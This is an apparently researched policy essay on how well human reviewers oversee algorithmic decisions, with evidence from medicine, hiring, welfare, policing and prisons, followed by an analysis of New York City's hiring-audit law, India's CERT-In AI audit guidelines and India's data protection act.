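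Doctors sometimes reject good advice too. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. Models have improved greatly since then, so the loss from ignoring them is probably larger now.

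Results from a real clinic are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes on patients who had first talked to a chatbot with notes on patients who had not, and found no detectable difference, so the physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot. But nobody had planted errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have caught any.

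### When explanations help

Choices in the JRC's experiment shifted against women even though the screen clearly showed the generic AI's preference for men. Regulators often hope that explanations will help reviewers spot mistakes. Both AI groups saw explanations, so the shift might have been even larger without them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which suggests that an explanation helps if it makes checking easier. A 2023 experiment by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues supports this idea. Explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong route through a maze that was hard to solve unaided.

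A loan officer can easily check the shopkeeper's missed repayment against a bank statement. A reason such as "irregular income pattern" is much harder to check and may just make the officer more confident in the refusal. A regulator could therefore ask banks to attach the evidence to each reason.

### What override rates show

Government use of such systems also provides evidence, though without experimental controls. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. It put about 30 per cent in the third profile, which offered little help in practice. Clerks could change the profile but did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

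The clerks had more influence than that figure suggests. They interviewed each person and had to match the answers to fixed options, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes the discretion this involved. A clerk who wanted someone in a better profile could choose a different option instead of overriding the result, and the statistics would record agreement with the software.

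In Spain, police officers question women who report domestic violence and enter their answers into a system called VioGén, which estimates the risk of another attack. The risk level helps determine the protection each woman gets, from occasional checks to regular patrols. Officers may change the risk level, but they accept it about 95 per cent of the time. The German algorithm project reframe[tech] traces that figure to a 2014 study, although officials were still citing it ten years later.

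A judicial review of 98 killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims, or 56 per cent, at negligible or low risk, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The scores still carry some information, since a larger share of all women with active cases, about 85 per cent, were in the lower categories. But the 95 per cent figure does not show whether officers had information that should have made them raise the rating in those 55 cases.

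Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the staff who validate its results agree with it in at least 95 per cent of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). In 2014 data, more than four in five of the inmates it predicted would reoffend did not. Staff could not have caught many of these errors, because they could not have foreseen who would stay out of trouble. But such close agreement with such an unreliable tool suggests that the validators add little. The prison service has updated RisCanvi since 2014 but has published no newer data on its accuracy.

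### How review can add errors

A higher override rate would not necessarily be better. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 500 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30 per cent of the wrong decisions, leaving 350, but they also overturn 2 per cent of the 9,500 right ones, creating 190 new errors. The review costs the organisation money and raises the total number of errors from 500 to 540.

There are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct is more than 19 times the share of right decisions they overturn. If they overturn 2 per cent of right decisions, they would have to correct more than 38 per cent of wrong ones. The table shows several ways to do better.

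| Reviewers' performance | Errors corrected | Errors added | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0% | 500 |
| Correct 30% of errors, overturn 2% of right decisions | 150 | 190 | 3.4% | 540 |
| Correct 50%, overturn 2% | 250 | 190 | 4.4% | 440 |
| Correct 30%, overturn 1% | 150 | 95 | 2.5% | 445 |
| Correct 60%, overturn 0.42% | 300 | 40 | 3.4% | 240 |
| Correct 30%, overturn 2%, but review only refusals | 120 | 32 | 1.5% | 412 |

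For the last row, suppose that 2,000 of the decisions are refusals and that these include 400 of the 500 errors. The reviewers are no more skilled than in the second row, but they now check only refusals, where errors are more common. They also have a fifth as many cases, so they could spend five times as long on each. But nobody looks for the 100 wrong approvals. A welfare office might accept this, because wrongly taking away a family's food does more harm than paying somebody by mistake.

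Two of the rows have an override rate of 3.4 per cent, but 540 errors remain in one and 240 in the other, so a regulator who sees only the rate cannot tell good review from bad. A very low rate is more informative because it limits how many errors the reviewers can have corrected. If the Polish software put 5 per cent of people in the wrong profile, clerks who changed 1 per cent of profiles corrected at most a fifth of the mistakes, not counting any they prevented while entering the answers.

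Review also becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If only 100 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, reviewers who overturned 2 per cent of the right ones would add 198 errors, more than they could remove by catching every mistake.

### Green's argument about blame

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight can do harm beyond such errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and identified two flaws. First, the policies rely on oversight that, on the evidence, people cannot provide. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, since an agency can answer any objection by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

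If the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing it. A Spanish officer who left a low score in place formally made the decision, although someone else designed the questionnaire, set the weights and decided how many cases the officer would handle that day. This can also make a score harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate in Catalonia would find it very difficult to appeal RisCanvi's output, because judges consider that the prison administration makes the decision. The SCHUFA judgment has since reduced this problem for credit scores.

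Green's first point is well supported for reviewers who see many cases and little information, but less so for those who can investigate. The second is harder to test, because confirming it would require finding tools that an agency would have rejected if the rules had not offered human review as a safeguard. The argument is still a strong reason to distrust any agency that mentions its human reviewers but cannot say how many errors they catch.

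### The case for keeping people involved

Reducing errors is only one reason for human oversight. Natalia Morlas, who leads a Spanish victims' group, told the New York Times that a victim "has to be treated by people, not by machines" (The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025)). Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to a person who can change the decision, and the public needs someone to be accountable for it. A reviewer who routinely approves hundreds of decisions a day serves neither purpose, so these reasons mainly support giving people a way to appeal.

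Appeals also raise the share of reviewed cases that are wrong, because people who know that a decision about them is wrong are more likely to appeal. They also bring evidence that was never in the file. Bismillah Bee knew that her family had no car, which no official could have learned from the screen. But appeals miss people who don't know that they can complain, so an agency still needs to check some cases itself.

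There is also evidence that people and AI can do better together than either does alone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency. A woman in its database was 70 per cent as likely as a man to be among the AI's top recommendations, and 81 per cent as likely to make the list of candidates when recruiters skipped the recommendations and searched for themselves. When recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched, the figure was 85 per cent.

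Recruiters chose which vacancies to use the AI for, so the 4-point advantage over searching without it may partly reflect the type of job. The result is still encouraging, and the setup may help explain it. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender, whereas the JRC's screen listed gender and nationality. The recruiters could also look for other candidates instead of just accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestions.

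### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice has some experimental support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with two similar designs, in which people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People disliked the designs that worked best, so an employer would probably have to make them compulsory. Deciding first also takes time, because the reviewer has to work through the case without help.

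Warning doctors about particular cases looks promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The trial tested both cues together, so either might have produced most of the improvement. If the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green and the physician might be more likely to miss the error.

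The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias fell by 13 per cent when people first took a test designed to detect unconscious associations. The reduction is modest, and it may not last for a recruiter who takes the test once a year.

The evidence for giving reviewers more time per case and real authority to refuse is weaker, and comes mostly from places that lacked them. Polish clerks said they left profiles unchanged because they were short of time and feared their supervisors, and Green made a similar point about tight schedules in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). No trial cited here gave some reviewers much more time than others. Such a trial would be easy to run, and an agency that refuses to pay for more time should at least know what shorter reviews miss. Professionals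 interviewed by the JRC said that clear guidance on when to override would also help, and that they wanted to learn how their decisions had turned out.

Seeded test cases, such as job applications with deliberately wrong scores, are more useful for measuring review than for improving it. Airport security managers already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A bank could do the same with credit files to measure the share of errors its officers correct and the share of right decisions they overturn. In its draft guidance, the Reserve Bank of India asks banks to review their overrides. This information would make that guidance much more effective.

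Seeded cases work best when everyone agrees on the answer. A file that lists someone else's missed repayment is plainly wrong, but people may disagree about which of two job applicants a fair recruiter would choose. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that such disagreement makes it hard to prove in court that automation bias affected a decision, and describes expert testimony as the only workable method for now. An employer can avoid part of the problem by giving reviewers pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's gender.

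Green proposes institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its form of human review works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An agency could produce the evidence fairly cheaply by testing its own caseworkers on old cases, and Amsterdam came closer to this than most governments do when it piloted a welfare model. Public approval is a less certain safeguard, because most voters never claim the benefits in question and may care more about fraud than about wrongful refusals.

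Poland's experience gives this approach some support. While clerks were changing about one profile in a hundred, the state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, for example against single mothers and people with disabilities. The human rights commissioner challenged the law behind the system in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against the law in 2018 because the government, rather than parliament, had decided what data the software could use. The government then agreed to scrap the system by December 2019, about five years after clerks started using it.

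## Auditing AI: New York City's hiring law and India's CERT-In guidelines

Polish clerks rarely changed a profile, but the state audit office found that the system as a whole could discriminate. Auditors can find such patterns because they look at many decisions at once. Governments have begun to ask companies for audits of their AI. New York City requires one narrow test of hiring tools and can fine employers that skip it, while India's guidelines call for a broad examination of every AI system but state no penalty.

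### What an auditor needs

To find out whether the parcel company's CV-scoring tool treats women fairly, an auditor needs records of who applied, what score each person got and whom the recruiter interviewed. These records cover only what the tool has already done, so the auditor also needs access to the tool itself, to try it on new CVs, and perhaps to the training data, which may explain a strange result. Independence matters because an auditor who would lose a client by reporting bad results has a reason to make them look better. The auditor also needs a standard for what counts as passing. Without one, the auditor can't say whether a tool that selects women at 78 per cent of the rate for men has passed.

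Internal auditors, such as those in a bank's third line of defence, have the best access to records and staff, but they work for the organisation they are checking. An outside firm hired for a commissioned audit has its own reputation to protect, but the client chooses it, pays it and often decides what it may see. Regulators can demand records by law and do not depend on the organisation for income, but they are few and often arrive only after something has gone wrong.

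Who pays the auditor can change the result. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a 2013 experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not show which mattered most. Under New York's law, as in Gujarat before the experiment, companies choose and pay their own auditors.

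### The impact ratio

New York City passed Local Law 144 in December 2021 and, after two delays, began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to an FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit and they give the required notices. The audit must be less than a year old, and the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. It does not have to offer them a human assessment instead, unless another law requires one.

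The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is:

0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70

Under New York City's law, auditors calculate the selection rate for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

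US employers usually compare such a figure with the "four-fifths rule". Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, so the tool in the example would have to select at least 32 women to pass. The rule is a convention and does not define discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025).

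Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.70, or even 0.20, complies by publishing the number, although it could still face a discrimination case under other laws. A fixed threshold would be unreliable for small groups, because one decision can change the ratio sharply. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. An employer might also stop looking for bias once its tool reached 0.80. But without a pass mark, the law depends on applicants, journalists and regulators reading the published figures and responding to them.

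### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure accuracy. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1.00 but would be useless for finding qualified applicants. A tool could also select equal shares of men and women while choosing less qualified women over more qualified ones.

For scoring tools, the median can also differ from the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1.00. The employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, of whom 70 are men and 30 are women. The interview rates are 14 per cent for men and 6 per cent for women, which would give a ratio of 0.43.

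Auditors do not have to examine age or disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Lara Groves and colleagues that attributes this partly to industry lobbying while the city was writing the rules. The omission is serious because the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal agency settled, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not have tested for that. Auditing for disability would be harder than auditing for age, because employers often have no record of it and asking every applicant would conflict with data minimisation.

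The same difficulty affects sex and ethnicity, since many applicants decline to state them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women state their sex, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 34 of the women. The ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. Another 60 applicants leave the question blank, and the tool selects 21 of them. If those 60 are 30 men and 30 women, and the tool selected 18 of the men and 3 of the women, the true ratio across all applicants is 0.64. This example is deliberately extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be hiding a breach of the rule.

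They also criticise the opaque way audits combine data. Pooling several employers' applicants gives the auditor a bigger sample, but it can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them it selects 40 of each, and at the tenth it selects 40 men and 20 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.50 at the tenth employer but 0.95 in the pooled data. A woman applying to the tenth employer would find the pooled figure on its careers page, which would not reveal the disparity.

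### Silence that nobody can interpret

These weaknesses matter only when an employer publishes an audit, and few do. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, about five months after enforcement began. The students found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The students found no audit for 95 per cent of employers, but the researchers say nobody can know how many of those employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have done the audit and decided not to publish the result, or published it somewhere the students did not look. An employer with no notice on its website might have emailed one to applicants.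 From outside, an employer that has done nothing wrong looks the same as one that has hidden evidence of bias. The researchers call this situation "null compliance".

The compliance rate is very uncertain because it depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If only 10 per cent did, 39 employers should have published an audit, and the 18 that published one represent a compliance rate of 46 per cent. If 60 per cent did, 235 should have published one, and the rate is below 8 per cent. The higher rate would suggest that employers were starting to comply with a new law, and the lower one that they were ignoring it.

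The definition of a covered tool causes much of the problem. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a company gives the tool's score a weight of 40 per cent, and the interview and work experience 30 per cent each, the law applies. If another company uses the same software but gives the score 30 per cent and the other two criteria 35 per cent each, the law does not apply, even though both companies may reject the same people. Few recruiters calculate with weights, so an employer can describe its process in a way that keeps the tool outside the law. South Korean companies and US federal agencies can make a similar argument about human involvement, but the agencies have to publish a summary of their reasons if their system is presumed to be high-impact.

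Employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish them. The penalty is 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at 547,500 dollars a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.60 would help the people bringing it. The 13 different audit reports in the study contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96 per cent were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, or employers with worse figures may not have published them. The data are consistent with either explanation.

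A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found more audits but did not solve this problem. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law will not cover all of it. A team of six spent hundreds of hours searching, because the city has no public register and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. The law relies on applicants to make informed choices, but someone deciding whether to apply for a job can't do a search like that.

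The city could make a missing audit easier to interpret by requiring every large employer to file a short annual statement in a public register. The employer would either link to its audit or declare that it uses no covered tool and briefly explain why. This would take an honest employer little effort. A false declaration would itself be a violation, and inspectors could use the statements to decide where to start.

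### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

Inspectors could also find out by asking, but DCWP relied on complaints. Wright and colleagues point out that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, and that they knew of no complaints by the time they published. This is unsurprising, because applicants who do not know that software scored them have no reason to complain about it.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, examined the law's first two years, from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, his office called enforcement "ineffective". It criticised the handling of complaints and found that some of DCWP's compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

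RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP had spotted only one potential violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors identified 17 potential violations that it had overlooked. Those 17 are unproven, and state auditors face the same vague definition as everyone else. Thirty-two companies are also too few to estimate how many employers in the city comply. Still, the gap suggests that DCWP had not looked carefully.

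According to DiNapoli's newsletter, reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants most need an inspector in these cases because they can't see the problem themselves.

DCWP committed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The report could supply the number that Wright and colleagues lacked if it counts how many employers use such tools, but it will not require any employer to disclose more.

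In an August 2026 survey of new rules on AI at work, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still described the Comptroller's finding of significant enforcement gaps as the main development in New York. They contrast New York with Illinois, which since January has required employers to give notice of AI use and prohibited its discriminatory use. Unlike the Illinois law, New York's audit rule does not itself prohibit discrimination. But a rejected applicant still needs evidence of discrimination, and a good audit is one of the few places to find it.

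### CERT-In's guidelines

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the agency within MeitY that handles cyberattacks, issued India's guidelines on 4 November 2026. Its *Advisories* page lists them as "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines", but they cover well beyond security.

Organisations in every sector should classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The risk level depends on how severe an incident would be, how autonomously the system makes decisions, how sensitive, extensive and exposed the data is, and whether the organisation could reverse the damage. It appears to determine how deep, frequent and independent the audit must be, and how much documentation and human oversight the system needs.

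For the shopkeeper's bank, some of these factors suggest low risk and others suggest high risk. An officer signs every refusal, so the credit model has little autonomy, and the bank can reverse a wrong refusal. But the model uses bank statements, and if thieves publish them, nobody can undo the leak. The bank would probably have to put the model in one of the upper tiers because of the data, even if it thought the decisions were low-risk.

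Audits at every tier cover nine domains, including governance and accountability, data quality and privacy, model risk, bias and fairness, and explainability. Organisations should also be able to trace training data, configurations, prompts and system changes, and let someone verify them independently. Outsiders lacked these records in Telangana. A data quality audit there might have caught the false matches, which an ordinary security audit would miss because nobody had attacked the system.

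Security and fairness are worth examining together. In an advisory on 20 November, CERT-In described attackers who had altered business records so that legitimate payment systems made unauthorised payments that could pass all the usual checks. A credit model has the same weakness, because even a fair and accurate one will refuse the shopkeeper if someone has tampered with the credit file.

Organisations must report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. The six-hour deadline suits break-ins, which a bank may notice within minutes, but not discrimination, which may take months of decisions to detect. The shopkeeper complained after six months, which is slightly longer than 180 days, so the bank could have deleted the relevant log a few days before the complaint.

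Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that the requirements for high-risk and critical systems apply uniformly, including to startups. This is right from the borrower's point of view, since a refusal by a small lending app does as much damage as one by a large bank. But the cost weighs more heavily on small firms. If an audit costs a million rupees, that is 5 per cent of revenue for a lender earning 20 million rupees and 0.005 per cent for a bank earning 20 billion. Small lenders that buy the same model could share the cost of testing it, as long as the auditor also reports results for each lender separately.

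The document's greatest weakness is legal. According to Hindustan Times, it cites no legal provision as its basis, gives no date from which it applies and sets no consequence for ignoring it. By contrast, the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva reports that CERT-In issued its general audit guidelines, the *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), under section 70B of the Information Technology Act. CERT-In's binding 2022 directions, issued under the same section, already require organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. A bank that ignored those two duties could therefore face legal consequences whatever the status of the new document, but the checks on fairness and explainability have no such legal support.

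India may also lack enough qualified auditors. The 2025 guidelines rely on firms approved by CERT-In, and the government's Press Information Bureau counts 231 of them. If each firm audited 50 AI systems a year, they would cover 11,550, a small number for a country of India's size. The firms specialise in cybersecurity and may not know how to test whether a bank's credit model disadvantages a caste.

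### The two designs compared

| | Local Law 144 | CERT-In's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Hiring and promotion tools with a decisive influence | All AI systems, in four risk tiers |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and ethnicity | Nine domains, including privacy, fairness and explainability |
| Who decides whether or how the rules apply | The employer | The organisation, using CERT-In's risk factors |
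| Auditor's independence | Required, but the employer chooses and pays | Varies with the risk tier |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | 500 to 1,500 dollars per violation per day | None stated |

The advantage of New York's narrow test is that two competent auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. India's guidelines cover far more of what can go wrong, but their instruction to examine "bias and fairness" leaves the auditor to choose the measure. One auditor might compare approval rates for men and women while another compares how often the model wrongly predicts that each group will default, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the same bank. CERT-In could reduce this problem by specifying a few measures for common uses such as credit and hiring.

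India's scope rule is better because it covers every system, so an organisation has to put even a minor tool in a tier. The organisation might choose too low a tier, but an inspector could compare that choice with the reasons for it. Employers in New York, by contrast, may have no record of considering whether the law covers a tool.

Publishing audits is harder for India than for New York because a list of security weaknesses would help attackers. A bank therefore has a sound reason to keep that part of its audit confidential. That reason does not apply to approval rates, which CERT-In could ask organisations to publish separately.

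### How much access is enough

Neither design ensures that auditors see enough of the systems they audit. In New York, employers usually lease their hiring tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. The law puts no duty on the vendor because the city has no authority over developers based elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors cherry-pick results.

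Many outside auditors have only query access, meaning they can send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex can reveal a lot, but the auditor finds only the problems they think to test for. If a CV-scoring tool used 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there would be 1,048,576 possible combinations, and 10,000 queries would cover less than 1 per cent of them. The auditor could easily miss a rule that marked down women who had attended one particular college.

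*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that auditors who can examine a model's internal values and calculations can search for harmful behaviour far more efficiently than those who have to guess at inputs. They can also check whether an explanation matches what the model does. The paper calls for auditors to see documents and data from outside the model as well, such as training data and the developer's own test results. The case for access to the internals is very strong for a points table, because the auditor could read the rule about the college in a minute. A large neural network's internal values are much harder to interpret, and the documents may prove more useful.

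Companies object that an auditor could leak trade secrets, perhaps while working for a competitor. Telangana's IT department gave a similar reason when it refused to release source code. The concern is legitimate, but it is a stronger reason to limit what auditors disclose than what they see. Financial auditors routinely read confidential accounts. A vendor could let the auditor examine the model on the vendor's premises, on a computer with no internet connection, under a contract that bars the auditor from working for rivals for a year.

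Security is a stronger objection. Every extra copy of a model or its training data can be stolen, and CERT-In's own warnings about AI-driven attacks show that the danger is real. A leak of one of the most capable general-purpose models could let criminals run it without its safeguards. A stolen CV-scoring model would be of little use to anyone except a competitor or an applicant who wanted a higher score. The applicants' personal data needs more protection than the model does, but the auditor can work with much of it with the names removed.

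An auditor who gets only query access can still report honestly by stating what they could not test. New York City could require that statement in every published summary, so applicants could see whether the auditor had examined the tool or only a spreadsheet of its past results. The requirement would also give employers a reason to prefer vendors that let auditors inspect their tools.

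## India's data protection act and the limits on collecting data

A lender that collects only the data it needs protects applicants better than an auditor who works with records without names. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, limits what data organisations may collect and how long they may keep it. These limits take effect on 13 May 2027 and have large exceptions.

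### Consent, purpose and erasure

PIB's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), an explainer from the government's press office, lists data minimisation among the Act's seven principles. The Act itself does not use the term, but its definition of consent includes a version of the rule. Under section 6, in India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), a person's consent covers only the data necessary for the purpose the organisation has stated. The Act gives the example of a patient who lets a telemedicine app read their phone contacts. The app does not need the contacts to provide medical advice, so the consent does not cover them, even though the patient agreed. The same would apply to a lending app that wanted the shopkeeper's contacts.

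This is stricter than an ordinary consent rule, which doesn't protect people who need a loan urgently and will agree to anything. But its effect depends on how narrowly the data fiduciary, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, states its purpose. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require a notice that itemises the data and describes the specific service, so a vague purpose such as "to improve our products" would probably not be enough.

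The organisation must erase the data when the person withdraws consent or the purpose has ended, unless another law requires it to keep the data. It must also make sure that data likely to be used in a decision about someone is complete, accurate and consistent. The accuracy duty would help the shopkeeper, whose credit file contains a namesake's missed repayment, more than minimisation would.

Section 7 lets organisations process data without consent for a list of "legitimate uses", and it has no general requirement that the data be necessary. For example, an employer may process data "for the purposes of employment", though it is unclear whether this covers job applicants. For state benefits, however, the Rules limit a welfare department to the data it needs for the benefit.

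### What is in force in December 2026

The Act and the Rules start in three stages.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions, the legal basis of the Data Protection Board, the power to make rules |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, and the Board's power to investigate breaches of the registration conditions |
| 13 May 2027 | Limits on data, erasure, individual rights, most duties of data fiduciaries, exemptions and most penalties |

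A consent manager is a company that lets people give, review and withdraw consent for many organisations in one place. Firms can now apply to the Data Protection Board of India to become one, but the Board has no chairperson or members to consider them. The ministry invited candidates for chairperson and four members in May, but an official said it had still not settled the appointments as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The announcement of the application portal named no members either, according to Rijo's *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026).

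The ministry had proposed an earlier deadline of 13 November 2026 for the largest data fiduciaries, according to Mondaq's *MeitY Plans to Cut Short DPDP Compliance Timeline*. It seems not to have adopted that change, since the official statement in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) still gives May 2027 as the deadline for data fiduciaries' duties, with no exception for large ones.

Borrowers have some protection until then. Rules from 2011 under the Information Technology Act let companies collect sensitive data, such as bank account details, only when they need it for a lawful purpose. The Reserve Bank has also barred lending apps from reading phone contacts and call logs since 2022, but neither this ban nor the 2011 rules would limit what a welfare department collects.

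From May, the Board will be able to fine an organisation up to 500 million rupees for collecting too much data and up to 2.5 billion for failing to secure it. An organisation that collects less data has less data to leak, so the larger fine may encourage data minimisation more than the smaller one does.

### The European and constitutional tests

The GDPR's minimisation rule, Article 5(1)(c), applies whatever legal ground an organisation relies on. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) breaks the rule into three requirements. Data must be adequate for the purpose, which can mean collecting more of it. For example, one bad month of sales would be too little for a bank to judge the shopkeeper on. Data must also be relevant, which excludes the shopkeeper's blood type, and limited to the minimum that achieves the purpose.

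*Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022) cites the European Data Protection Board's view that data minimisation covers the volume, types and level of detail of data. If a model uses only an applicant's age band, the bank does not need to keep the date of birth in the model's data. The Indian Act does not state this explicitly, but a date of birth is arguably not "necessary" when an age band would do.

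India's Constitution sets another test, which already applies. In *Puttaswamy v Union of India* (2017), nine Supreme Court judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right. The state may intrude on it only with a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. In a second *Puttaswamy* judgment in 2018, on Aadhaar, the majority divided proportionality into four questions: whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure serves it, whether a less intrusive alternative would work equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the person's rights.

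Suppose a state checks everyone who claims rations against the vehicle register. Saving food for poor families is a legitimate aim, and the register helps to identify car owners. It would take evidence to show whether a home visit would work equally well. Checking claimants' exam results, which Telangana's joined databases also held, would fail at an earlier step because exam results have nothing to do with eligibility.

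A minimisation rule alone has no equivalent to the last question. A lender could define its purpose as "predicting default as accurately as possible" and argue that any data that improves accuracy is necessary. Under proportionality, the extra accuracy must also be worth the intrusion. In 2018 the court applied the test to storage too. It upheld most uses of Aadhaar for welfare, but limited the storage of authentication records to six months, where the regulations had allowed the authority to archive them for five years.

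### Exemptions for the state, research and public data

The Act's exemptions are broad, and several of them matter for high-impact AI.

| Exemption | Condition | What no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| State security and public order | The central government names the state body | The whole Act |
| Enforcing the law | The processing is to prevent, detect or investigate a breach of any law | Consent, necessity, accuracy, erasure and individual rights |
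| Research and statistics | Nobody uses the data for a decision about a particular person | The whole Act, if the processing meets standards in the Rules |
| Public data | The person published it, or someone had a legal duty to publish it | The whole Act |
| Startups and other named firms | The central government names the firm or class of firms | Notice, accuracy, erasure on completion, and access |

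A welfare department that matches databases to catch false claims could invoke the exemption for detecting breaches of the law. If a court accepted that, families it wrongly flagged would lose the protection of the Act's accuracy duty and its limits on data, though the department would still have to keep the data secure. Even without this exemption, the Act does not require the state to erase data once it has served its purpose. The Rules partly restore that duty for benefits by letting departments keep data only as long as they need it.

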